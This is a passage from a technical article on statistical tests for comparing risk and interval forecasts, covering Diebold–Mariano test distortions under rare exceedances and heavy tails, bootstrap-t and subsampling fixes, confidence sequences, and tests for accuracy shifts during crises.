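| Normal | 250 | 7 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 10.8% | 0.8% |
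| Normal | 1,000 | 29 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Normal | 4,000 | 115 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Student t | 250 | 4 | 18.6% | 18.4% | 17.4% | 6.4% |
| Student t | 1,000 | 16 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Student t | 4,000 | 63 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% |

In the 250-day samples, the Diebold–Mariano test favored the wider interval at most 0.3% of the time. Coelho proves that, in large samples, the probability that the test favors the narrower interval is at least the probability of observing no misses, whichever forecast is better. This bound explains the direction of the error but not its size, because with normal outcomes and 250 days, the chance of no misses is below 0.1%. Nearly all of the 12.0% therefore comes from samples with a few misses.

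The two standard small-sample corrections changed the rates by at most 1.5 percentage points in any simulation. They adjust for noise in the variance estimate, but the problem here is skewness.

A bootstrap-t test estimates the skewness from the data. The user draws n days with replacement from the sample and computes

t* = √n · (d̄* − d̄)/σ̂*,

where the starred quantities come from the resample. After several hundred repetitions, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of t* replace −1.96 and 1.96 as critical values. If the differentials are correlated over time, the user resamples blocks of days.

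In the fixed-forecast example at the 97.5% level, a 250-day sample with two exceedances gives DM = −3.0, which counts as strong evidence for the lower forecast under the usual test. But about 13% of the resamples contain no exceedance and give a t* of minus infinity. The lower critical value is therefore also minus infinity, and the bootstrap-t test does not reject. The bootstrap can't help when the sample itself has no exceedances, because every resample then has none either. This may partly explain why the bootstrap-t test still rejected too often with only four expected misses.

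Bauer warned against relying on the bootstrap in short samples. That warning is compatible with the bootstrap-t result, because Bauer's pairwise tests bootstrapped only the variance and kept the normal critical values. The bootstrap-t version also lost little power. In samples long enough for a test with known variance to reach 80% power, the bootstrap-t version had 68% to 88%, compared with 74% to 84% for the ordinary test.

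Coelho found that the ordinary test wrongly favored the narrower interval at least twice as often as its nominal rate in every case with fewer than 25 expected misses. With t-distributed outcomes, this also happened with 31, 35 and 63 expected misses. Users can count the misses before running any test, and it seems easy to report that number next to the result.

### Seven stock indices

To see whether the same pattern appears in market data, Coelho compared VaR and ES forecasts for seven stock indices, including the S&P 500, the DAX and the Nikkei 225, using prices from January 2000 to September 2026. The forecasts came from six models, including historical simulation and GARCH, which gave 15 pairs of models to compare per index. Coelho scored the forecasts with a loss function that is consistent for VaR and ES jointly. He or she then ran the Diebold–Mariano test in separate 250-day windows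 and checked whether each significant result had the same sign as the average loss differential on all the other days.

| | Normal critical values, 97.5% | Normal critical values, 99% | Bootstrap-t, 97.5% | Bootstrap-t, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant results favoring the less cautious model | 73% | 80% | 51% | 60% |
| Contradicted by the other days: less cautious model favored | 18.4% | 21.1% | 12.9% | 14.2% |
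| Contradicted by the other days: more cautious model favored | 6.9% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 6.3% |

In the median window, losses exceeded at least one of the two VaR forecasts on nine days at the 97.5% level and on four days at the 99% level. These counts are higher than a single correct forecast would give, because they cover two forecasts and because the models somewhat understated the risk.

At the 97.5% level, 73% of significant results in the short windows favored the less cautious model, and the share was only slightly lower, at 67%, over the full evaluation periods of 15 to 22 years. At the 99% level it fell from 80% to 51%, so the short samples caused most of the imbalance there.

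The other days are an imperfect benchmark, because the model that is better in one year may be worse in the rest. Even a perfect test would then produce contradictions, so the gap between 18.4% and 6.9% is more informative than either figure. To estimate the uncertainty in that gap, Coelho resampled whole calendar years, because all the pairs for an index share the same returns and markets fall together. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points at the 97.5% level, and from 0.0 to 18.9 at the 99% level. The direction fits the theory and the simulations, but these data alone would not establish it firmly at the 99% level.

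### Comparisons that stay valid at every sample size

Banks and regulators receive forecasts and losses one day at a time, and may want to act as soon as one model looks worse. The Diebold–Mariano test is not valid for this use. Someone who recomputes it every day at the 5% level and stops at the first significant result will reject a true null far more than 5% of the time, because each new day adds another chance to reject it.

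A confidence sequence lets the user check the result daily and stop at any time. It gives an interval for the average expected loss differential after each day, and with 95% probability all the intervals contain the true value. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) constructs such sequences for bounded scores without assuming that the data are stationary.

The method works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null is that the lower of two 99% VaR forecasts is at least as good as the higher one every day. A gambler starts with $1 and multiplies it each day by 1 + d/H. The money shrinks by 1% on a day when the portfolio's loss exceeds neither forecast, and is multiplied by 1.99 when the loss exceeds both. Under the null, the expected wealth never grows, so by Ville's inequality (1939) the probability that the wealth ever reaches $20 is at most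 1/20. The test can therefore reject the null at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches $20.

If no loss falls between the forecasts and the true exceedance rate is 2%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.0039 a day. At that pace, the wealth reaches $20 after about 765 days and 15 exceedances.

The bet is safe because the gambler knows the worst possible d in advance. Jiao, Wang and Zhao (2025) use such bets in *Standard and comparative e-backtests for general risk measures* to compare a bank's internal model with a regulator's standard one. Rejecting this null shows only that the lower forecast was worse on some days. Choe and Ramdas argue that the average over time is usually the more useful target, since few people believe that one forecaster is better every day.

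In *Sequential model confidence sets*, Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to more than two forecasters. They point out that differences in tick loss are bounded given the forecasts, so the method applies to quantiles even if the outcomes are unbounded. In their study of wind-gust forecasts, some forecasting methods dropped out of the set and later returned, which a single test at the end would not have shown.

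Coelho's confidence sequence is designed for rare exceedances. For each candidate value m of the average differential, it tracks the wealth

exp[λ Σ (dₜ − m) − V],

averaged over several stakes λ. The penalty V is roughly ½λ² times the sum of the squared deviations of dₜ from its quiet-day value. Since these deviations are zero on quiet days, V grows only when an exceedance occurs. The lower end of the interval is the largest m for which the wealth reaches the rejection limit, and the upper end comes from the same calculation with the signs reversed. The guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution of outcomes.

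In the simulations with equally good forecasts, this confidence sequence wrongly indicated a difference in at most 0.1% of samples. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) offers a simpler large-sample version, but that version relies on an approximation that fails when misses are rare. For 99% intervals, Coelho found that the large-sample version wrongly indicated a difference between equally good forecasts at some point in 58% to 60% of samples with normal outcomes and 72% to 75% with t-distributed ones.

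The guarantee requires more data. When Coelho compared a correct interval with one that was too narrow, the sequence detected the difference after a median of 191 to 237 misses at every coverage level from 80% to 99.5%. A correct 97.5% VaR takes about 32 years to produce 200 exceedances. A version of the sequence tuned to a planned sample length needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many observations as the Diebold–Mariano test for the same power. At 99.5% coverage, a cruder sequence that used only the range of the differential needed 50 to 73 times as many observations as Coelho's.

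On seven public data sets, including electricity prices and road traffic, the tuned sequence detected a difference in 18% of pairs of 99% interval forecasts, while the Diebold–Mariano test detected one in 54%. Coelho also applied both methods to the first half of each evaluation period. All 15 significant results from the sequence had the same sign as the average differential in the second half, compared with 90% of the 49 from the Diebold–Mariano test. For a single comparison at a date fixed in advance, the bootstrap-t test is more practical. The confidence sequence is worth using, despite detecting fewer differences, when someone will monitor the result or contest it.

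### Expected shortfall can be compared in only one direction

With tick loss, the gap between the forecasts caps the differential. ES has no such cap. With losses counted as positive, the joint loss that Coelho uses for a VaR forecast v and an ES forecast e is

S(v, e; y) = (y − v)₊/((1 − τ)e) + v/e + log e − 1.

On a day without an exceedance, this score again depends only on the forecasts. When the loss exceeds the VaR, the score rises with the loss at the rate 1/((1 − τ)e), which is higher for a lower ES forecast. The disadvantage of the forecaster with the lower ES therefore grows without limit as the loss grows.

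Suppose two forecasters agree on a 97.5% VaR of 2%, but A puts the ES at 2.5% and B at 3%. On a quiet day, A leads by 0.049. On a day with a loss y above 2%, the differential is

d = −0.049 + 2.67(y − 2),

so B leads by 2.6 after a loss of 3% and by 21 after a loss of 10%. If the true ES is 2.5%, A has the lower expected loss, by 0.016 a day. Now add a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 61% in a day. The true ES rises to about 2.7%, and A's advantage disappears. Yet 97.5% of one-year samples contain no such day and look exactly as they did before.

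The same construction works for any sample length if the loss is made rarer and larger. Coelho uses it to prove that, without an assumption about the tail of the losses, no test can establish that the less cautious ES forecast, A, is better. If a test is wrong at most 5% of the time under every distribution with a finite mean, it will also find A better at most 5% of the time when A really is better. This holds even if both VaR forecasts are known to be nearly correct.

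Concluding that A is worse requires no such assumption. On days when A has the lower ES forecast, replacing an extreme loss with a smaller one that still exceeds both VaRs can only improve A's score relative to the other forecast's. An evaluator can therefore cap losses at a level fixed in advance, such as twice the higher ES forecast, and compute a confidence sequence from the score differentials on the capped losses. If A is worse on these losses, it is also worse on the original ones.

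For the seven stock indices, this method was never conclusive within a 250-day window. Over the full period, for 48% of model pairs at the 97.5% level and 44% at the 99% level, it showed that the less cautious model was worse on the days when it was less cautious. The Diebold–Mariano test never significantly contradicted these results.

The asymmetry matters for the comparative backtests that Nolde and Ziegel recommend to bank regulators, which compare a bank's own model with a standard one. A bank whose model gives a lower ES, and so a lower capital requirement, can't prove from past losses alone that its model is better. Coelho recommends that regulators who want to reward such models state the largest loss they consider possible. A bound makes the comparison feasible in principle, but it must be tight to help much. An investor who owns shares without borrowing can't lose more than 100%,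 but that bound still allows the 61% loss in the example.

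## What happens when the losses themselves have heavy tails?

Heavy tails can give the loss differential infinite variance, and the usual critical values of the Diebold–Mariano test are then wrong however long the evaluation period. Rare exceedances can also make the test go wrong, even if outcomes are bounded, but that problem fades as exceedances accumulate.

### The tail index and the central limit theorem

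Suppose the probability that a loss differential d exceeds x in absolute value falls roughly like x^(−κ), where κ is the tail index. Doubling x then divides the probability by about 2^κ, so a smaller κ means a heavier tail. The average of |d|^p is finite for p below κ and infinite for p above it. Therefore d has infinite variance if κ is below 2 and no mean if κ is below 1.

The central limit theorem works because no single day matters much in a long sample. The largest of n independent differentials is of order n^(1/κ), while the ordinary fluctuations of the other days sum to order √n. With 10,000 days, these are 10 and 100 if κ = 4, but 464 and 100 if κ = 1.5. In the second case the worst day outweighs the rest, and its share does not shrink with more data.

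The average still converges to the true mean if κ is above 1, but slowly, with an error that shrinks like n^(1/κ − 1). To halve the error, an evaluator needs four times as much data when the variance is finite, eight times as much when κ = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as much when κ = 1.1. The sum, suitably scaled, tends to a stable distribution, a family that includes the normal as the case κ = 2.

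### The limit of the test statistic

Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, derive what happens to the test. They start from a simple form of the statistic,

T = Σdₜ / √(Σdₜ²).

When κ is between 1 and 2 and the forecasts are equally good, the numerator and denominator grow like n^(1/κ), and their ratio converges in distribution to ξ/ζ, where ξ is stable with index κ and ζ² is positive and stable with index κ/2. ξ and ζ are dependent because the same few extreme days dominate the numerator and denominator. Frederiksen and colleagues assume that the dependence between distant days fades and that clusters of extremes do not last too long. They verify these conditions for autoregressive, GARCH and stochastic-volatility processes. For autoregressive differentials, they also prove that using a Newey–West standard error with a fixed number of lags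 changes the limit only by a constant factor.

*Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails* (Yamashita, 2021), written with Kim and Meddahi, was the forerunner of this work. It derived a non-normal limiting distribution under narrower conditions and found that this distribution departs most from the normal when the tails are heavy and asymmetric.

Lopsidedness matters because it moves the center of the distribution. Let p₊ be the share of extreme differentials that are positive and p₋ the share that are negative. For independent differentials, the formula of Frederiksen and colleagues gives the limit a mean of

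(p₊ − p₋) · Γ((1 − κ)/2) / [√π · Γ(1 − κ/2)],

where Γ is the gamma function. With nine positive extremes for every negative one, the mean is −0.6 for κ = 1.5 and −4.7 for κ = 1.1, although the true average differential is zero.

The sign is negative because the extreme loss differentials are positive. As with rare exceedances, most samples contain too few of these extreme days, which lowers both the average differential and its standard error. When a sample does contain one, it inflates the numerator and denominator together, which pulls the statistic toward 1. False rejections therefore mostly favor the forecast that occasionally makes enormous errors, and a significant result against that forecast is, if anything, more trustworthy than usual.

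### How often the test rejects a true null

Frederiksen and colleagues simulated loss differentials from the process dₜ = 0.5dₜ₋₁ + Zₜ, where the shocks Zₜ are independent and stable with mean zero. Extremes are equally likely in both directions in the symmetric design, and 90% of them are positive in the skewed design. The table shows how often, across 10,000 samples, tests with a nominal level of 5% rejected the true null of equal accuracy.

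| Tail index κ | Diebold–Mariano, symmetric, 1,000 days | Diebold–Mariano, skewed, 1,000 days | Diebold–Mariano, skewed, 100,000 days | Subsampling, skewed, 1,000 days | Subsampling, skewed, 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9% | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| 1.3 | 6.1% | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.7 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
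| 1.9 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

When the tails are symmetric, the test stays close to its nominal level even if the variance is infinite. The 70% figure in Frederiksen and colleagues' abstract arises only when the losses are strongly skewed and the tail index is close to the point where the mean ceases to exist. At κ = 1.5, which is nearer to the value they estimate from real forecasts, the test still rejects three to four times as often as it should, and a hundred times more data barely reduces the error.

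### Which comparisons are exposed?

Heavy-tailed outcomes do not always produce heavy-tailed loss differentials, because part of the outcome can cancel when one forecast's loss is subtracted from the other's. How much cancels depends on the loss function.

Squaring a forecast error halves its tail index, since (error)² exceeds x exactly when the error exceeds √x. But for two forecasts f_A and f_B of the same outcome y, the squares of y cancel:

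(y − f_A)² − (y − f_B)² = (f_B − f_A)(2y − f_A − f_B).

If the gap between the forecasts stays moderate, the loss differential is linear in the outcome y and has the same tail index κ as y. If the gap widens in proportion to y, as it can when both depend on the same volatility, the index falls to κ/2.

Heavy-tailed outcomes affect tick loss less, because the loss differential grows with the gap between the two forecasts, not with the outcome. The differential therefore has the same tail index as the gap. The CRPS averages tick losses over all levels, so its differential is also bounded once the two forecasts are given.

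The gap can still have a heavy tail if a forecast reacts strongly to past extremes. A GARCH forecaster computes tomorrow's variance as

σₜ² = ω + αyₜ₋₁² + βσₜ₋₁²,

so the volatility forecast inherits the tail index of returns. If returns really follow this model with standardized shocks z, κ is the solution of E[(αz² + β)^(κ/2)] = 1. With normal shocks, α = 0.10 and β = 0.89 give an index of about 4. When α + β is below 1, κ is always above 2, so the tick-loss differential has finite variance. At α + β = 1, the integrated GARCH model, κ equals 2 and the variance is just infinite. *Extreme Conditional Tail Moment Estimation under Dependence* cites evidence that this case is plausible for exchange rates and interest rates.

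The log score can have infinite variance even when the forecasts are well behaved. Compare a normal density with a Student t density that has ν degrees of freedom, both scaled to the right volatility. At a standardized outcome z, the t forecast leads by

z²/2 − ½(ν + 1) log(1 + z²/(ν − 2)) + constant.

For large z, the first term dominates. With ν = 3, the lead is 6.5 at five standard deviations and 41 at ten. If the shocks are Student t, z has tail index ν, so the difference in log score has tail index ν/2 and infinite variance when ν is below 4. Two t densities are much safer to compare, because their log scores differ only by a multiple of log z in the far tail, so every moment of the difference is finite.

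| Comparison | Tail index of the differential | Variance infinite if |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, moderate gap between forecasts | κ | κ < 2 |
| Squared error, gap proportional to the outcome | κ/2 | κ < 4 |
| Tick loss | that of the gap between forecasts | index of the gap < 2 |
| VaR and ES jointly, moderate forecasts | κ | κ < 2 |
| Log score, normal against Student t | ν/2 | ν < 4 |
| Log score, two Student t densities | all moments finite | never |

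The Amisano–Giacomini tail weights don't protect against heavy-tailed losses, because they approach one in the tail. The Berkowitz test doesn't have this problem under its null hypothesis, because the normal scores of a correct forecast are normally distributed however heavy the tails of the outcomes are.

Some theory requires more than a finite variance. Coroneo and Iacone's fixed-smoothing critical values are derived for a differential with four finite moments, which for the normal and Student t comparison means ν above 8. Many of the earlier simulations use five degrees of freedom, which gives the differential a tail index of 2.5. Its variance is then finite and the normal limit is correct, but convergence can be slow.

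*Where does the tail begin* reports that tail indices of returns in developed markets often lie between 2 and 4, while stock indices and exchange rates in emerging markets may have infinite variance. Tick-loss differentials for the S&P 500 should therefore have finite variance, but loss differentials for variance forecasts may not. If returns have a tail index of 3, the realized variance, which sums squared returns within the day, has an index of 1.5, and its squared forecast error has an index of 0.75. Yamashita (2020), *Three Essays on Financial Risk Management and Fat Tails*, applied several tail-index estimators to the loss differentials of variance forecasts, and the estimates were mostly below 2. The first chapter identifies squared error as the loss most likely to cause infinite variance.

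If the tail index is below 1, the expected loss does not exist, so the hypothesis that two forecasts have equal expected losses is undefined. The standard test does not reveal this problem. In simulations with κ = 0.5 and 10,000 observations, it rejected in 1.0% of samples. Frederiksen and colleagues propose multiplying T by the average absolute differential, which raised the rejection rate to 36%. But a rejection doesn't show which forecast is better if neither has a finite expected loss, so changing the loss seems more useful. One option is squared error on the logarithm of volatility, because the logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one with finite moments. However, the best forecast under this loss is mean log volatility, so forecasters need to know about the change in advance.

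### Critical values from blocks of the data

The bootstrap does not always solve this problem. Yamashita points out that the usual theory for the stationary bootstrap, which resamples blocks of random length, also assumes more than two finite moments. Frederiksen and colleagues, like Yamashita, use subsampling instead.

1. Compute T from all n differentials.
2. Choose a block length b, much shorter than n, and compute the same statistic from days 1 to b, days 2 to b + 1, and so on. This gives n − b + 1 block statistics.
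3. Take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the block statistics as critical values.
4. Reject equal accuracy at the 5% level if T lies outside them.

Under the null hypothesis, a block statistic has approximately the same distribution as T, because dividing by √(Σdₜ²) removes the scale at either sample length. Each block keeps its days in order, so the block statistics reflect the autocorrelation. The user doesn't need to estimate κ, skewness or the long-run variance. Frederiksen and colleagues prove that the method has the correct size in large samples, with either finite or infinite variance, provided that b grows with n but b/n goes to zero. *A unified approach to self-normalized block sampling* (Bai, 2015) extends a related method to long-range dependence, where correlations fade too slowly for the usual theory.

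The theory doesn't specify a block length. Short blocks miss slow dependence, while long ones leave too few separate blocks. Frederiksen and colleagues use 1.5√n, rounded down, which is 47 for 1,000 days. They mention three alternatives: simulating from a fitted model, looking for a range of block lengths over which the critical values are stable, and Yamashita's rule based on estimated tail thickness and skewness. With one year of data, the blocks would be 23 days long and only about ten would fit side by side. That is far too few to estimate a 2.5% quantile, which is why the simulations start at 1,000 days.

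Even with long samples, subsampling does not fully solve the problem in the worst case, the skewed design with κ = 1.1. It can also lose power, because a real difference between the forecasts shifts the block statistics as well as T. The shift in a block is about (b/n)^(1 − 1/κ) times the shift in the full sample. With 1,000 days and b = 47, that is 22% when the variance is finite, 36% when κ = 1.5 and 76% when κ = 1.1. In the last case, the critical values move almost as far as the statistic, and the simulated power rose only slowly with the sample size. When the variance was finite, the loss of power was modest. With 2.1 or 2.5 degrees of freedom, the Diebold–Mariano test had more power for symmetric t shocks, while subsampling had more for skewed ones. With three or more degrees of freedom, the two had similar power.

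### Ten risk forecasts for the Korean won

Frederiksen and colleagues applied both tests to ten forecasts of the 5% quantile of daily returns on the won–dollar exchange rate. Three were historical quantiles over rolling windows of 125, 250 and 500 days. Four came from GARCH models, including one called G-FZ that was estimated by minimizing a joint loss for VaR and ES. The other three came from score-driven models, which update the forecast after each day in proportion to the slope of the loss. Frederiksen and colleagues estimated the parameters of the seven models on 1990s data and kept them fixed for the evaluation, which covered 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025.

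G-FZ significantly beat all nine rivals on the standard Diebold–Mariano test. With subsampling, it was no longer significantly better than any of the three rolling windows, although the results still favored it over most of the other models. Among the 21 pairs of a rolling window and a model, the model was significantly better in 11 under the standard test and in none under subsampling. Both tests favored the 125-day window over one of the score-driven models.

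Frederiksen and colleagues attribute this to a heavy and skewed tail. For the 500-day window and G-FZ, they estimate a tail index of about 1.5, and 86% of the largest differentials come from days when the rolling window did worse. These figures are similar to those in the simulation where the standard test rejected a true null about 17% of the time.

But the skewness is in the wrong direction for this explanation. When the rolling window has the enormous losses, false rejections should mostly favor the rolling window, and here the standard test favored G-FZ. The critical values are also skewed in the opposite direction from the theory. With positive values favoring G-FZ, T is 5.23 and the critical values are −2.09 and 6.29. A block dominated by one huge differential has a statistic close to 1 or −1, while a block needs at least 40 days with differentials of the same sign to reach 6.29.

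Persistence in the loss differences seems a more likely cause. After a turbulent period, a 500-day window keeps its VaR too wide for up to two years, so its loss exceeds G-FZ's by a similar amount each day. The 119-day blocks capture much more of this dependence than the 20 lags in the Diebold–Mariano standard error. If persistence is the cause, the standard test still overstated the significance of the difference, but mainly because of slow dependence.

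Lost power may also have contributed to the failure to reject. Frederiksen and colleagues did not subtract the full-sample average from the differentials in each block, so any real advantage of G-FZ raises the critical values. For the 125-day window, T is 3.42, just below the critical value of 3.61, and the average differential alone raises a typical block statistic by about 0.5. The centered version they describe for confidence intervals might well have rejected here. The results show that the evidence for G-FZ over rolling windows is weaker than the standard test implied, but not that the rolling windows are as good.

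### How to recognize the problem

The most direct check is to compute the largest day's share of Σdₜ². For 1,000 independent normal differentials, the share is about 1%. With κ = 1.5, it averages about 40% in long samples and doesn't fall as the sample grows. If one day accounts for a large share, there is little reason to trust the critical value of 1.96, particularly when the other extremes have the same sign.

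The usual estimate of the tail index is Hill's. The user sorts the absolute differentials, takes the k largest and computes

κ̂ = k / Σ log(|d|₍ᵢ₎/|d|₍ₖ₊₁₎),

where |d|₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest and the sum runs from i = 1 to k. For independent data, the standard error is about κ̂/√k. An estimate of 1.5 from the largest 1% of 6,333 days would have a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.9. With the 20 largest of 1,000 days, the interval runs from 0.8 to 2.2, so it does not even settle whether the mean exists. Extremes that come in clusters widen these intervals further.

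The choice of k adds another uncertainty, because a small k gives a noisy estimate and a large k includes days that don't belong to the tail. A Hill plot shows the estimate for every k, and users look for a range where it is stable, but even a stable estimate can be misleading. If the absolute differentials were log-normal with a standard deviation of 2 for the logarithm, the largest 1% would give an estimate of about 1.5, which implies an infinite variance, although every moment is finite. The low estimate would still be a useful warning, because the normal approximation would be poor in samples of ordinary length.

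For log scores, the natural check is to examine the tail of the standardized shocks. Sun and Zhou (2012), in *How to apply GARCH model in risk management*, find that residuals from an estimated GARCH model are not a robust way to detect heavy-tailed shocks, and base their test on the tail index of the returns instead. Given this uncertainty, choosing which test to run from a tail-index estimate seems unwise. With several years of data, a user can report the standard result next to subsampling results for a few block lengths, and examine the largest loss differentials whenever the two disagree.

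## Do the tests stay reliable when the evaluation period includes a crisis?

Suppose forecast A's loss is lower than B's by 1 on each of 200 calm days and higher by 4 on each of 50 crisis days. The average loss differential is zero, and so is the Diebold–Mariano statistic. Yet using A on the calm days and B on the crisis days would have given an average daily loss 0.8 lower than using either forecast throughout.

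A crisis also makes the tests less reliable when the forecasts do differ on average, because a shift in the mean of the differential distorts the estimated long-run variance. Evaluating the crisis separately leaves few exceedances to test. On average, 50 days contain 2.5 exceedances of a correct 95% quantile forecast and 0.5 of a correct 99% forecast. People also usually pick the crisis dates after seeing the outcomes, which can reintroduce the forecaster's dilemma.

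### A shift in the mean looks like dependence

If the crisis fills the last 50 days of the example and we add independent daily noise with a standard deviation of 3, the differential has a variance of 13, with 9 from the noise and 4 from the shift. Its sample autocovariance at lag k is about 4 − 0.084k, so the autocorrelation is 0.30 at one day and still 0.18 at 20 days, even though the noise itself is uncorrelated.

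The Newey–West estimator treats this pattern as dependence and gives a long-run variance of about 28 with a bandwidth of 5 and about 81 with a bandwidth of 21. If B also had an extra lead of 0.6 every day, the test statistic would be 3.2 with the variance of the noise, but only 1.8 or 1.1 with these estimates.

The right variance depends on the question. If the question is which forecast was better over these 250 days, taking their one crisis as given, the noise is the only source of uncertainty and the variance estimates are far too high. Choosing a forecast for future years adds uncertainty about how often crises will occur. The variance should then be larger, but one crisis is too little data to estimate it.

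### Using what was known the day before

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test whether anyone could have predicted which forecast would do better. Their null hypothesis is

E[dₜ₊₁ | information at time t] = 0 on every date.

If it holds, the differential is uncorrelated with everything known the day before. The user picks a few such variables, zₜ, for instance a constant and an indicator for a VIX close above 30. With m̄ as the average of zₜdₜ₊₁ over n days, the statistic is

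n · m̄′Ω̂⁻¹m̄,

where Ω̂ estimates the long-run covariance matrix of the products zₜdₜ₊₁. Under the null it has approximately a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each variable in z. For one-day forecasts, Ω̂ is simply the average of d²zz′, because the null rules out autocorrelation in the products.

Suppose the VIX closed above 30 before every crisis day in the example and before no other day. The statistic is then (Σd)²/Σd² for the calm days plus the same ratio for the crisis days, or about 20 + 32 = 52, compared with a 5% critical value of 5.99. If the VIX had closed above 30 before only half of the crisis days, the statistic would still be about 20. After a rejection, the user can regress the differential on z and choose the forecast with the lower predicted loss each day.

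Like the Amisano–Giacomini test, the Giacomini–White test allows the distribution of the data to change over time, but forecasters must estimate their models on a window of limited length. Giacomini and White also assume that the data have short memory. The user must choose z, including the VIX threshold, before looking at the losses.

McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (the same main title as the original paper), objects that the null is almost never true. Under squared error, the null requires the true conditional mean to lie exactly halfway between the two forecasts on every date. If this held for the inflation forecasts of Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan, it could hold for those of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs only if J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs always issued the same forecast.

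Tick loss leads to a similar condition. If q_A is the lower forecast and F the true distribution function given today's information, the expected differential is

∫ (1 − F(x)) dx − (1 − τ)(q_B − q_A),

with x running from q_A to q_B. It is zero only if the probability of exceeding x, averaged over the gap between the forecasts, equals 1 − τ. The true quantile therefore has to lie between the two forecasts every day, and the null fails as soon as one of them is exactly right.

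McCracken found that the test has low power, so it can't be relied on to reject even an implausible null. In simulations with the lagged differential in z, it typically rejected a false null less than 25% of the time with up to 175 forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, the rate ranged from about 10% to 70% when the forecaster's estimation window had the wrong length. These violations were subtle, and a large crisis reversal is much easier to detect. With 1,000 one-step forecasts, the test rejected a true null at close to the intended 5% rate, but only when Ω̂ allowed the variance to change. Otherwise, it rejected a true null 16% to 19% of the time.

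Because the null is so narrow, the size of the predictable difference matters more than the p-value. A rejection is useful if one forecast is better by a worthwhile margin when the VIX is high.

### Letting the data choose the dates

The fluctuation test, which Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published in 2010, needs neither a crisis date nor a variable that predicts one. It computes a Diebold–Mariano statistic over a rolling window of k days,

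Fₜ = Σd / (σ̂√k),

where the sum covers the k days around t and σ̂² is the long-run variance estimated from the whole sample. The test rejects equal accuracy on every date if the largest absolute value of Fₜ is too high. The critical value allows for the search over dates. With a window of 30% of the sample, it is 3.01 at the 5% level instead of 1.96.

In the example, such a window has 75 days. The last one contains 25 calm days and all 50 crisis days, so its differentials add up to about 175. With a bandwidth of 5, the statistic is 3.8 and the test rejects. With a bandwidth of 21, the reversal inflates σ̂, so the statistic is only 2.3 and the test misses the instability it is meant to detect.

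The theory also assumes that the window is a fixed share of the sample and contains many observations. In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, windows covering 10% of the sample distorted the test's size, while longer ones reduced its power against brief changes. The test is better suited to slow shifts in relative accuracy than to a crisis lasting a few weeks.

### Accuracy that depends on an observed state

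Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, model the differential directly as

dₜ₊ₕ = μ + θ · 1{Sₜ ≥ γ} + uₜ₊ₕ,

where S is an observed variable, such as the VIX, and h is the forecast horizon. The differential averages μ below the threshold γ and μ + θ above it. Equal accuracy in both states means μ = θ = 0. A smooth version replaces the jump at γ with a gradual change.

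This would be an ordinary regression test if the user knew the threshold γ. But γ is usually unknown and has no meaning under the null, so the chi-square distribution does not apply. Odendahl and colleagues compute a Wald statistic for μ = θ = 0 at every candidate threshold between the 15th and 85th percentiles of S. They use either the largest value or one of two averages as the test statistic, and simulate its critical value. The simple average had the best size, rejecting a true null about 10% of the time with 50 forecasts and 6% to 7% with 200.

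They also simulated reversals that cancelled out over the full sample. The Diebold–Mariano and fluctuation tests had no power, however large the reversals, while the power of the threshold tests rose quickly as the reversals grew. The simulated state was independent from day to day, which put the fluctuation test at a disadvantage because its rolling window is more likely to catch a state that persists, as crises do.

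The restriction on γ matters for rare crises. In ten years of daily data, a 50-day crisis makes up 2% of the sample, but the highest threshold allowed puts 15% of days, about 375, in the upper state. With the numbers from the example, the average differential in that state would be (50 × 4 − 325)/375 = −0.33, which still favors the calm-market forecast. A user interested in such a crisis would do better to fix a higher VIX threshold in advance and use the conditional test.

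The theory requires the loss differential to be stationary and to have more than four finite moments under the null, a strong assumption for heavy-tailed losses. A model could instead let an unobserved state switch at random, but Odendahl and colleagues warn that such a model can misclassify fat tails as switching. In their unreported simulations, this led to too many rejections.

In US data, the threshold test detected differences in forecast accuracy that were not visible in averages. Forecasts of the US equity premium from 1966 to 2011 based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates were more accurate than the historical mean when economic growth was low, but not on average. Neither the Diebold–Mariano nor the fluctuation test rejected equal accuracy. Job vacancies and new orders for durable goods improved forecasts of industrial production when financial conditions were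 tight.

After a rejection, one needs each forecast's average loss in each state to tell whether the better forecast improved in the crisis or only deteriorated less than the other.

### A very short burst

The Covid recession affected only two or three quarters of GDP data. In *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024) prove that a single large enough loss differential drives the absolute Diebold–Mariano statistic to 1. A single huge log-score miss has the same effect. The shock must grow faster than the square root of the sample size, so in a sample of 250 days it must be much larger than about 16 standard deviations. The fluctuation test has the same weakness because it uses the same variance estimate.

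For a burst at a known date, they adapt a test that Donald Andrews proposed in 2003, called the S test:

1. Subtract the average differential from the differentials in the burst, add up the results and square the sum.
2. Do the same for every block of equal length outside the burst.
3. Reject stability at the 5% level if the figure for the burst exceeds the 95% quantile of the other figures.

The test uses the distribution of the differentials outside the burst as a benchmark, so those differentials must be stationary. It works even for a burst of one observation because it does not rely on a central limit theorem.

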